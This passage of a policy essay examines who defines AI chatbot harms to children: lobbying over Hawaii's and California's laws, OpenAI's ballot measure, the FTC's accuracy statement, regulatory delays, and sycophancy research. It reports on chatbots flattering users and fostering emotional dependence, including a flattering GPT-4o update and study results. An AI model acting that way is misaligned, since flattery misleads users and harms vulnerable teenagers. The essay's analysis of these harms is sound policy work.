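Some of Google's reasons for its requests are good. California and New York already used three-hour reminders, and a company can hardly adjust a child's settings if the child never logs in. But a 15-year-old could avoid the protections by using a chatbot as a guest.

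The request about lawsuits shows the strongest signs of capture. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for more openness about AI, testified that California, Washington and Oregon all let people sue over chatbots, and that technology companies had stayed neutral on this in all three states. In Hawaii, Google asked legislators to remove the clause allowing such lawsuits. They went further, and the final text bars anyone from using the act "to support a private right of action under any other law". That seems to stop a family from citing a company's breach of the act as proof of negligence.

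Legislators also protected AI model developers from liability when another company's companion chatbot breaks the law. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds on other companies' models, had asked for nearly the opposite, arguing that firms like it can't fix flaws inside a model they don't control. Google did not ask for the developers' protection in its February testimony, but Stigler would have expected large developers to do better than a small local business.

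Even so, legislators kept the hourly reminders and did not give companies a year to prepare, and Hawaii previously had no comparable chatbot law. Any capture here looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

As introduced, the bill required measures against "statements that simulate emotional dependence", the clause that mattered most to the distressed teenager. Hawaii's attorney general's office recommended deleting the clause because nobody had defined the phrase and a court might strike it down. In its testimony, Google had praised the measures against romantic or sentient personas in the same subsection. By March the clause was gone, and Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance complained that a chatbot could still tell a child, "No one will ever understand you the way I do."

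The testimony suggests that the state's own lawyers, rather than Google, were behind the removal of the clause. But their doubts don't fully explain the result. According to Tobin, the lawyers' office had proposed amendments to a stricter House bill with a ban on techniques "intended to foster emotional dependency", and a committee had accepted them. Legislators could have used that wording in SB 3001.

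The final definition of an "AI companion" also has no single obvious author. It covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The 15-year-old's chatbot mostly agreed with what the teenager said, so it might not qualify. Tobin's group had asked legislators to define companion systems separately, but surely not to leave out other systems.

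Public testimony also doesn't include the lobbying that companies do through other people. In 2025, Google emailed small business owners to ask them to sign a petition against a California bill on browser privacy settings (The Markup, 2025). Google had taken no public position on the bill, and one recipient called the email "intentionally misleading". A legislator who received the petition would have seen the names of small business owners, not Google's.

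### OpenAI's ballot measure

In California, OpenAI tried to put its preferred definition of harm directly to voters. Its first proposal largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). A rival proposal from the advocacy group Common Sense Media would have banned some AI products for children. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*.

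OpenAI and Common Sense Media were unlikely partners on a ballot measure about AI safety for kids. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense co-sponsored the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense's chief executive, James Steyer, said his group had written the initiative to protect children and did not want to confuse voters with competing measures. In Common Sense Media's announcement, he called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country.

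The proposal would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, stop targeting advertisements at children and pay for independent audits. But the duty to assess and reduce risks covered only "severe harm", which meant significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company that found its chatbot was making thousands of teenagers depressed would have had no duty under that section to act unless physical injuries were likely to follow.

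The measure also listed outputs that "promote isolation from family or friends", as examples of statements that might lead a child to think the chatbot was human. This sounds better for the 15-year-old than the law California eventually passed, but this teenager knows the chatbot is a machine. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have argued that the item didn't apply, and the measure's grammar would have supported that reading.

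Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. Families could still have sued individually under other laws. Legislators could later have amended the measure only with a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. The two-thirds requirement might not have been much of an obstacle, since Adam's Law passed with far more support than that. The requirement to further the measure's purposes would have given companies grounds to challenge any new definition of harm in court.

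In a March 2026 letter, a coalition of child safety and technology policy groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, said the measure protected OpenAI instead of children and would set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them. By then, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. LAist reported that two other groups told lawmakers the measure would shield technology companies from accountability.

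OpenAI and Common Sense halted their ballot initiative, but much of its design survived in SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as building on the initiative's framework, and it includes the initiative's risk assessments, crisis protocols and parental controls. The Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the bill's first version, like the initiative, protected children only from severe harm. Legislators later widened the definition to include severe psychological harm and let injured children sue. OpenAI had considerable influence over the topics the law covered, but much less over its final definition of harm.

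A company that loses in the legislature can still lobby the governor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lobby Gavin Newsom before the children's chatbot bill passed, according to Gizmodo (2026). Newsom signed that bill, but in 2025 he had vetoed AB 1064 after what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, called a "lobbying blitz". The timing of the veto is suspicious, but Newsom's stated worry about an accidental ban had a basis in the bill's text. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, someone would need to show that he would have signed AB 1064 without the lobbying.

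### Money for candidates and attorneys general

Political groups funded by the AI industry are spending record amounts against state candidates who support tougher rules, according to Axios. The best known, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Even if the targeted candidates win, the spending may deter other legislators from pursuing AI bills.

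Stigler's theory works best when an industry has a common interest, but AI companies disagree about which rules would suit them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

Attorneys general also have campaigns to pay for. The Republican and Democratic attorneys general each have a national association that raises money from companies, including some that the same officials may investigate. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that lawyers for an oil and gas company had written almost all of a letter about air pollution that Oklahoma's attorney general, Scott Pruitt, sent to federal regulators on his letterhead.

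Pressure can also come from a company's opponents. The *Times* reported the same year that a law firm working for Hollywood's trade association had drafted most of a letter in which Mississippi's attorney general accused Google of profiting from piracy. An attorney general who sues a chatbot company may therefore be serving another industry. Firms that sell age-checking software, for example, would gain from a strict definition of harm to children. That is a reason to ask who drafted the complaint, though it wouldn't make the definition wrong.

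### The FTC's statement on "accuracy"

Politicians can influence an official's decisions without industry's help. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by March, with that list still pending, Republican lawmakers in several states were holding back on AI safety bills for fear of angering the White House.

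The order also required the FTC to explain how its powers apply when developers alter a model's outputs because of state law (Inside Privacy, 2026). The FTC responded on July 1 with a *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The proposal relies on the FTC's power over deception, not unfairness. The FTC assumes that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to be designed to be accurate and objective, partly because companies present them as suitable for so many tasks. If a company secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal, consumers don't get what the company led them to expect. The FTC argues that this can be illegal even when the company is trying to comply with a state law. A company may be able to avoid the problem by telling users truthfully what its model is designed to do.

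The FTC's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which addressed "algorithmic discrimination". A recruitment tool trained on the past decisions of an employer that rarely hired women might rank women lower. Colorado's legislators would have called the low rankings a harm and expected someone to correct them. On the FTC's theory, an undisclosed correction might suppress accuracy. But the uncorrected tool is accurate only about whom the employer used to hire, not about who would do the job well.

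The FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into advancing the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law displaces it wherever the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. The FTC's announcement calls the act "recently revised".

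A more basic problem with the preemption argument is that Colorado's law and federal law may not conflict much. Without an explicit instruction from Congress, federal law generally displaces a state law only if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. By the FTC's own account, a company might satisfy Colorado by correcting its model and the FTC by disclosing the correction.

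Free Press (2026), a media policy group, stressed that the FTC would still have to prove that a company made a misleading claim or omission that mattered to consumers. A general belief that AI ought to be neutral wouldn't be enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the FTC having this role at all. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government can't make itself the "arbiter of truth" and urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The foundation had filed joint comments with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future.

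The basic idea is reasonable. The think tank FDD argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help, so its integrity is a consumer protection issue. A company that advertised an honest companion but secretly trained it to agree with lonely teenagers would also be steering it away from accuracy. The FTC could apply the same theory to the case of the 15-year-old, but its announcement focuses on ideology.

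The executive order asks Congress to leave state child safety laws alone, and the FTC chose Colorado's discrimination law as its example, not the state's chatbot act. Still, the word "accuracy" gives chatbot laws little protection. Every law against encouraging self-harm leads chatbots to withhold some true information, such as which doses of a drug are lethal. The FTC hasn't called that suppression, and it would be absurd to do so. But if withholding some true information is acceptable, officials must decide which omissions count as suppression, and the President can influence who those officials are.

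The statement has little legal force. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes that it isn't a rule and creates no new obligations. Another firm, BCLP (2026), found it "curious" that the FTC had asked for comments, since policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency gives. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC text as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since. A cautious company might change its model anyway, and state attorneys general relied on the same caution when they wrote to AI companies about sycophancy.

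### Removing the commissioners

Congress designed the FTC to resist political direction. No party may hold more than three of its five seats, and the 1914 act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner whose views he disliked.

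In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those failings. Slaughter sued, and that September the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerns whether Congress may restrict the President's power in this way.

The interim order alone had large practical effects. Only two commissioners remained when the agency canceled the Rytr order, and the vote to publish the accuracy proposal was also 2 to 0. The original Rytr case produced public dissents that later became the agency's position, but nobody dissented from the accuracy proposal, so companies and judges have no opposing opinion from inside the agency to consult.

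A serious argument for presidential control is that an official whom the President can dismiss is, in a sense, more accountable, because voters choose the President and have never heard of most commissioners. Much the same argument favours legislatures over experts on questions of value. But voters choose a president for dozens of reasons, and companies have little reason to redesign a product if the definition of harm changes with every election. If presidents can remove commissioners at will, a future Democratic president could use the same words, "unfair or deceptive", to demand the corrections that the FTC now calls suspect.

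A president cannot dismiss a state attorney general. Voters elect attorneys general in 43 states, which protects them from White House control, but donors and their own political ambitions can still influence their decisions.

### Which decider is hardest to bend

| Decider | Who can bend it most easily | How | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own managers and investors | Rewriting a policy | Public logs of changes; laws that enforce published frameworks |
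| Legislature | Companies with lobbyists and campaign money | Draft text, late amendments, a veto | Written testimony and recorded votes |
| Federal agency | The President | Orders and dismissals | Judicial review; commissioners from both parties |
| State attorney general | Donors and rival industries | Campaign money, ready-made letters | Other states; private lawsuits |
| Court | Companies that can afford to settle | Keeping cases from judgment; laws that bar lawsuits | Published reasons and appeals |

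Developers are the easiest to influence, because they need no outside persuasion to favour their own company. They also face political pressure. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to change what it counts as harmful bias.

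Courts are probably the hardest to influence in any one case, since a company can't privately lobby a judge about a pending lawsuit. But people with a stake in a case can still help elect the judge. A coal executive spent about $3 million to help elect a justice to West Virginia's highest court, and the justice then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the justice should have stepped aside. A chatbot company can legally, and more cheaply, persuade legislators to bar the lawsuits, so the clause on private lawsuits in a law like Hawaii's is more important than it looks.

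Judges also have limited power over a captured official. They can strike down a rule that exceeds the statute, and they could reject the FTC's view of Colorado's law. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so an official can usually protect a company by taking no action against it.

Published criteria and comment records make these decisions easier to scrutinize, though less than their supporters hope. The FTC's three-part test didn't settle the Rytr dispute, but it let outsiders see how weak some of the claims were. Hawaii's testimony shows which requests came from Google and which came from the attorney general's office. No comparable record shows who wanted the general duty removed from California's SB 1119 in August.

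Letting several states decide separately gives more protection, because a company that wins over one attorney general still has to deal with the others. Forty-two attorneys general signed the letter on sycophancy. A lenient bill can also spread from state to state, but a stricter law in one large state can limit the damage. Preemption by Congress would remove that protection and leave companies with only one legislature to persuade.

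A state can get some of the same benefit by dividing the decision between two bodies. In March 2026 industry supported Colorado's chatbot bill and child advocates opposed it, partly because of its exemptions. After the bill passed, the attorney general's office proposed to narrow one of those exemptions. Companies that had won the exemption from legislators had to defend it again before an official at a public hearing.

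## How quickly each route recognises a new harm

Splitting a decision between a legislature and an official makes capture harder but takes time. Critics of AI regulation often say that law moves too slowly for the technology, but they rarely specify how slowly or which step causes the delay.

The delay has three parts:

- the naming delay, from the first public evidence of a harm until a company policy, a statute or a court ruling describes it as one
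- the duty delay, from that description until companies have a binding duty to prevent the harm
- the enforcement delay, from the start of the duty until somebody first enforces it

### Dates for one harm

Chatbots that make people dependent by flattering them are a good test case, because developers, legislatures, state officials and courts have all dealt with them in some form. A reasonable date to measure each response from is April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o and users complained in public almost immediately.

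| Route | Names the harm | Duty begins | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2, 2025, after 7 days | No legal duty; one of OpenAI's standard tests from October 2025 | Only by OpenAI, which began its rollback on April 28, 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Never; the governor signed it on October 13, 2025 | January 1, 2026, for other harms | Not possible for this harm |
| California, SB 1119 | September 10, 2026, after 503 days | July 1, 2027, 294 days later | July 2027 at the earliest |
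| Colorado, HB 26-1263 and its rules | May 29, 2026, after 399 days | January 1, 2027, 217 days later | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Lawsuit by the Raine family | No ruling yet; the parents sued on August 26, 2025, after 123 days | Older than chatbots | None yet |
| Lawsuit by Megan Garcia | No final ruling; she sued on October 22, 2024, and won a preliminary ruling 211 days later | Older than chatbots | Settlement in January 2026, without a verdict |

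The starting date is partly a matter of choice. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published evidence in October 2023 that several companies' chatbots tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Counting from then would add 18 months to the naming delays for OpenAI, California and Colorado, but OpenAI would still come first and California last.

OpenAI withdrew the update very quickly and mentioned emotional over-reliance as a concern in its May 2 post. The company then took almost six months to add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. That was still far quicker than either state, but nobody outside the company could have enforced the test.

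California needed about 26 months to get from the first evidence of harm to a legal duty on companies. Only seven of those months passed between Senator Padilla introducing SB 1119 in February 2026 and the governor signing it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its obligations start six months later, according to Eichen and Leong. Legislators chose that delay to give companies time to prepare.

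Legislatures can choose to bring a law into force without delay. Hawaii's chatbot act took effect on the day the governor signed it, although Google had asked for a year. But legislators had already removed the clause on emotional dependence, so the act does not cover that harm. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws in September 2026. Only New York, California and Hawaii had one in force, and the other nine had chosen start dates in 2027.

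A family can sue as soon as somebody gets hurt, before anyone has defined the new harm, because the duty to take reasonable care already exists. The court defines the harm last, if it ever does. Adam Raine's parents sued four months after the flattering update, and more than 15 months later no judge or jury had decided whether OpenAI was responsible for Adam's death. Garcia's preliminary ruling took 211 days, slightly less than the 217 between Colorado's act being signed and taking effect, but it only let her case continue. Her complaint is also an imperfect match for this harm, since it concerns her son's dependence on a chatbot much more than flattery.

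State consumer protection laws have the same advantage, because states can sue under an old, broad ban before a new, specific one takes effect. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, all before the new duties on dependence began in California or Colorado. The drawback is that a company doesn't learn what the broad ban required until a judge decides, which is Kaplow's point about standards.

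### Seven months in Colorado

Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 on May 29, 2026. The attorney general's office published draft rules on August 11 and held its hearing on October 26, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Department of Law. That makes 74 days to write the draft, 76 for public comment and 67 to finish the text and prepare for it, for a total of 217 days, or about seven months.

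By early December the office did not appear to have adopted final rules. Crenshaw would have accepted staged starting dates instead of a year's delay. He also asked for a chance to correct violations before enforcement, and for an estimate of compliance costs, which the office hadn't published. If the office finished on December 31 and granted the full year, the delay before the rules' duties began would grow from seven months to nineteen. The duties in the statute would still begin on January 1.

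The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious" violations at first, which could lengthen the enforcement delay without changing any official date. The parents in Wilson's report were campaigning for a stronger act eleven weeks before this one was due to take effect.

Seven months is quick for a state, but whether it is quick enough for AI depends on how fast models improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On that trend, they would grow about fourfold between the signing of Colorado's act and the day it takes effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that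 period, between the draft rules and the hearing.

How much time horizons grow in 217 days depends on which estimate of the doubling time one uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put it at about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 197 days over its whole record, which would mean roughly threefold or twofold growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

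A model with four times the time horizon also isn't necessarily four times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI relates to the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

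For chatbots, the larger problem is that METR's tasks don't measure harms such as how attached a lonely teenager becomes to one. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart was limited to programming and AI research. The November update added more open-ended work, on which models did worse. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On OpenAI's own tests of emotional reliance, Astra did better than the model before it, so this harm may shrink as models improve.

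The comparison is good evidence that companies will be selling different models in January from the ones legislators had in mind in May, but it isn't evidence that Colorado's definition will be out of date. A chatbot that tells a child to keep secrets from adults does the same thing whether its time horizon is one hour or a hundred. The speed of change matters more when a definition assumes something about what the product can do. For example, a rule written for chatbots that only answer messages would not cover one that starts calling children.

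### Slower cases

Colorado's first attempt to regulate AI went much worse. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of "high-risk" systems. The harm it named was algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Polis had doubts when he signed the act and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

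The duties in Colorado's original AI Act were supposed to start on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, 47 days before that deadline, Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law (LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026)). The old act had also drawn a lawsuit on free speech grounds. The new one mostly requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision, explain bad outcomes and offer human review. It starts on January 1, 2027, more than 31 months after Polis signed the original.

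Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 act "never implemented". Legislators had named the harm in 2024, but the accompanying duty of reasonable care never began. A job applicant whom a biased system rejected in 2025 had to rely on older discrimination laws. Another reading is that legislators corrected a mistake before it did much harm. Either way, the statute was a poor guide to when companies would have to act. The new act avoids some of this uncertainty because its duties begin whether or not the attorney general has finished the rules. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that the act also directs his office to expedite them.

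Under the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, the FTC must follow a special procedure when it writes a rule defining unfair or deceptive practices. Besides publishing a draft and taking comments, as most agencies do, it must offer an informal hearing where interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Congress added further steps in 1980, after a fight over advertising to children.

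Lubbers (2016), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, measured how long FTC rules took under the Magnuson-Moss procedure. The average was almost six years, compared with less than one year for FTC rules under the ordinary procedure, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process*. The rule on consumer loan contracts took about nine years, from proposal in 1975 to adoption in 1984. At METR's current rate, six years would bring 20 doublings, or an increase by a factor of about a million, but a figure that large is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

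These averages probably exaggerate the effect of the procedure. The FTC uses the ordinary procedure when Congress has told it to write a particular rule, often by a deadline. For the children's online privacy rule, Congress had already settled most of the policy and gave the agency a year. Under Magnuson-Moss, the agency has to establish that a practice is unfair or deceptive, usually against an industry that disagrees. A Magnuson-Moss rule can also take less time than the average. The 2024 rule against fake reviews took about 21 months from the first notice to the final text. A federal rule on flattering chatbots would be harder to write than the fake reviews rule, because sellers of fake reviews have few defenders and nobody seriously disputes what a fake review is.

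### Why an early definition can be worse

A reasonable argument for moving slowly is that legislators who act early often can't describe a new harm precisely enough to regulate it, so they regulate something easier to identify that usually goes with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls these stand-ins proxies and collects cases in which a proxy stopped matching the purpose of the law.

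In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to settle an argument about people copying music at home. Legislators expected digital tape recorders to become common and wrote detailed rules for them, including a royalty on each machine. But their definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The law was already obsolete less than six years later, when the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover the device.

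A proxy can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but defined them so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Legislators had to repeal the law and write another.

The supercomputer case is the most useful one for AI because officials did keep updating the rule. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary machines improved, it raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000, doubling it about once a year. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that beat most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines couldn't achieve much, however often officials revised it. The government still kept this kind of limit until 2006.

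Chatbot laws contain many proxies for harm. SB 1119 treats daily use, which it limits to two hours by default, as a proxy for isolation, and excessive flattery, which it bans, as a proxy for part of what makes a child dependent. Both are sensible guesses. But if companies trained their models to stop praising children, and the models kept them online just as long by being patient, agreeable and available at 2 a.m., the companies would be obeying a rule that no longer did much to protect those children.

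Still, Congress wrote the taping act before many people owned a digital tape recorder, whereas about half of teenagers already use companion chatbots. Lawmakers can at least see the product. An early law can also produce evidence that waiting alone would not. SB 243, for example, requires operators to send California annual reports starting in July 2027.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule aimed at the right behaviour would prevent 100 serious injuries a year. A definition written today has a 50% chance of being right, and one written after a year of study has an 80% chance. Over ten years, the early definition would prevent 500 injuries on average. Waiting a year would prevent 720, all in the remaining nine years. Acting now and replacing the definition after a year would prevent 770. In this example, the case for delay depends on how hard the first definition is to change.

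### Making a definition easier to correct

Legislators can build correction into a law in several ways, which differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Remedy | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The provision expires | Opponents only have to block its renewal |
| Scheduled review | The provision stays | Officials can treat the review as paperwork |
| Emergency rule | The rule soon lapses, or stays without the usual debate | Judges may doubt that there was an emergency |

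A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It can remove useful protections as well as obsolete proxies. Congress's 1994 assault weapons ban had a ten-year sunset and ended in 2004 because supporters couldn't get it renewed. A 2030 sunset on SB 1119 would give companies that failed to keep emotional reliance out of the bill another chance to remove it, when fewer parents might be paying attention. A sunset therefore suits a proxy better than a whole law. California could let the two-hour limit expire after three years and keep the duty to assess psychological harm.

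Scheduled reviews are safer but easier to ignore. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality, though in other countries they often work well. Under California's SB 53, the state department's recommendations on definitions are due every year from 2027, but legislators can ignore them. A review would probably achieve more if the official conducting it could also change the definition.

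The article also recommends stating a law's purpose in its text, so that judges can interpret an outdated term in light of what legislators wanted. It notes that there is little evidence on whether this works, but adding such a statement would at least be easy. A sentence in Colorado's act about protecting children from becoming dependent on chatbots would have removed most of the doubt about the word "simulates".

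Emergency rules save the most time. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to stay within the limits. On October 17, 2023, the department announced a rule covering the modified chips. The rule took effect in less than a week, with comments to follow, but it came a year after the original restrictions. Emergency procedures shorten the delay before a duty takes effect, but officials still have to notice the problem and agree on what it is.

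Colorado's attorney general could use a similar power. State law lets an agency skip the usual notice if it finds that a rule is urgently needed for public health, safety or welfare, and the rule can then last up to 120 days. An emergency rule would suit a new product that had started giving children instructions for self-harm. Dependence is harder to treat as an emergency. The 15-year-old's trouble built up gradually, so an official would struggle to say when it became urgent.

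## Who has the knowledge to judge

Before adopting an emergency rule on dependence, an official would need evidence that chatbots were injuring children, and would then have to decide that the injury was bad enough to act on. Researchers can investigate the factual question of whether flattery makes a 15-year-old withdraw from friends, but deciding whether the resulting loneliness is a harm that a company must prevent requires a value judgment.

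Research on sycophancy shows how much of each question experts can answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have run large experiments on it, and California's legislative staff relied on one of those experiments.

### What the sycophancy study measured

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested 11 language models on three sets of prompts and measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

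| Prompts | Number | People endorsed | Models endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The best-known result is that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. Stanford University (2026) attributes that figure to the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because nothing can happen 51% more often than never. (The 87% in the table adds the reported gap of 48 to the human rate of 39%.)

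In their analysis of SB 1119, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the 49% figure to "deceptive, harmful, or illegal behavior". The study doesn't support this, because it gives no human rate for the harmful acts. The mistake is understandable, since the paper's summary mentions the 49% and the harmful acts in the same sentence. It probably made no difference to the bill, and a 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts is worrying enough, but the misapplied figure was the main number in the committee's case against sycophancy.

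Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which online opinion had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got the endorsing replies were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live chats. They also felt more certain that they were right, rated the replies as better, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back.

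In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a flattering reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The flattery had about the same effect on both groups. This suggests that one of the most common safeguards in chatbot laws, reminding users that they are talking to a machine, does little to reduce the effect of flattery.

### What an official would still need to know

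The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so the difference in people's willingness to apologise could mean that flattery reduced it or that criticism increased it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason, but an official needs to know how a flattering chatbot affects people who would otherwise have used a neutral one or none at all.

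Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI conversations. The flattered group was less satisfied with its real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had a single conversation with a flattering AI didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than people who had a neutral conversation. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical replies.

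Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they hadn't. They probably learned something useful from the AI and discounted its flattery. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect, but still didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

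Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the AI to push people apart. An official who had consulted those researchers as an advisory panel would have received confident but wrong advice. Experts are useful on questions of fact mainly for knowing how to run the experiment, and much less for predicting its result.

An adult choosing investments is in a very different position from a teenager who has fallen out with friends, so these studies don't really contradict one another. They do leave an official with several questions about the 15-year-old:

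- Does flattery affect children as it affects adults, and does it affect isolated children more? (Among adults, Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effect on people with weaker social ties.)
- Does the effect grow over months, especially if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations? Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history each time.
- Do lower scores on a questionnaire lead to lost friendships?
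- Do current models still behave this way? Both Cheng and Ibrahim used versions of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Researchers could in principle answer all of these questions, but a university ethics board is unlikely to let them assign lonely children to a flattering chatbot for two months. A company can compare versions of a model on real users, as OpenAI did on a small scale before releasing the update that made its model flattering.

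### Whether the injury counts

If the studies were done and teenagers' satisfaction with their friends fell as much as adults' did, by 0.19 points out of seven, the loss to any one child would be trivial. Across tens of millions of children, it might be the largest harm chatbots do or still be trivial, depending on whether small losses to many people add up to a large one. A legislator could also reasonably think that being slightly less satisfied with one's friends isn't an injury.

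Users' preferences don't settle the question. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% chose the flattering one, often because it made them feel understood. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people like some parts of sycophancy, such as excitement, but not obsequiousness. It also warns that the qualities that make an AI feel warm may also make it sycophantic. If so, a rule against flattery would take some comfort away from lonely teenagers.

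Values also affect how researchers measure the facts. Cheng and colleagues counted a lower willingness to apologise as a bad result, which makes sense when most people think the user was in the wrong. But a chatbot that tells a bullied teenager there is no need to apologise is giving good advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said that they were not trying to define ideal model behaviour, which varies between people and cultures. In the *Science* version they called on regulators to recognise sycophancy as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm". That may be good policy, but it requires both data and a judgment about what people owe one another.

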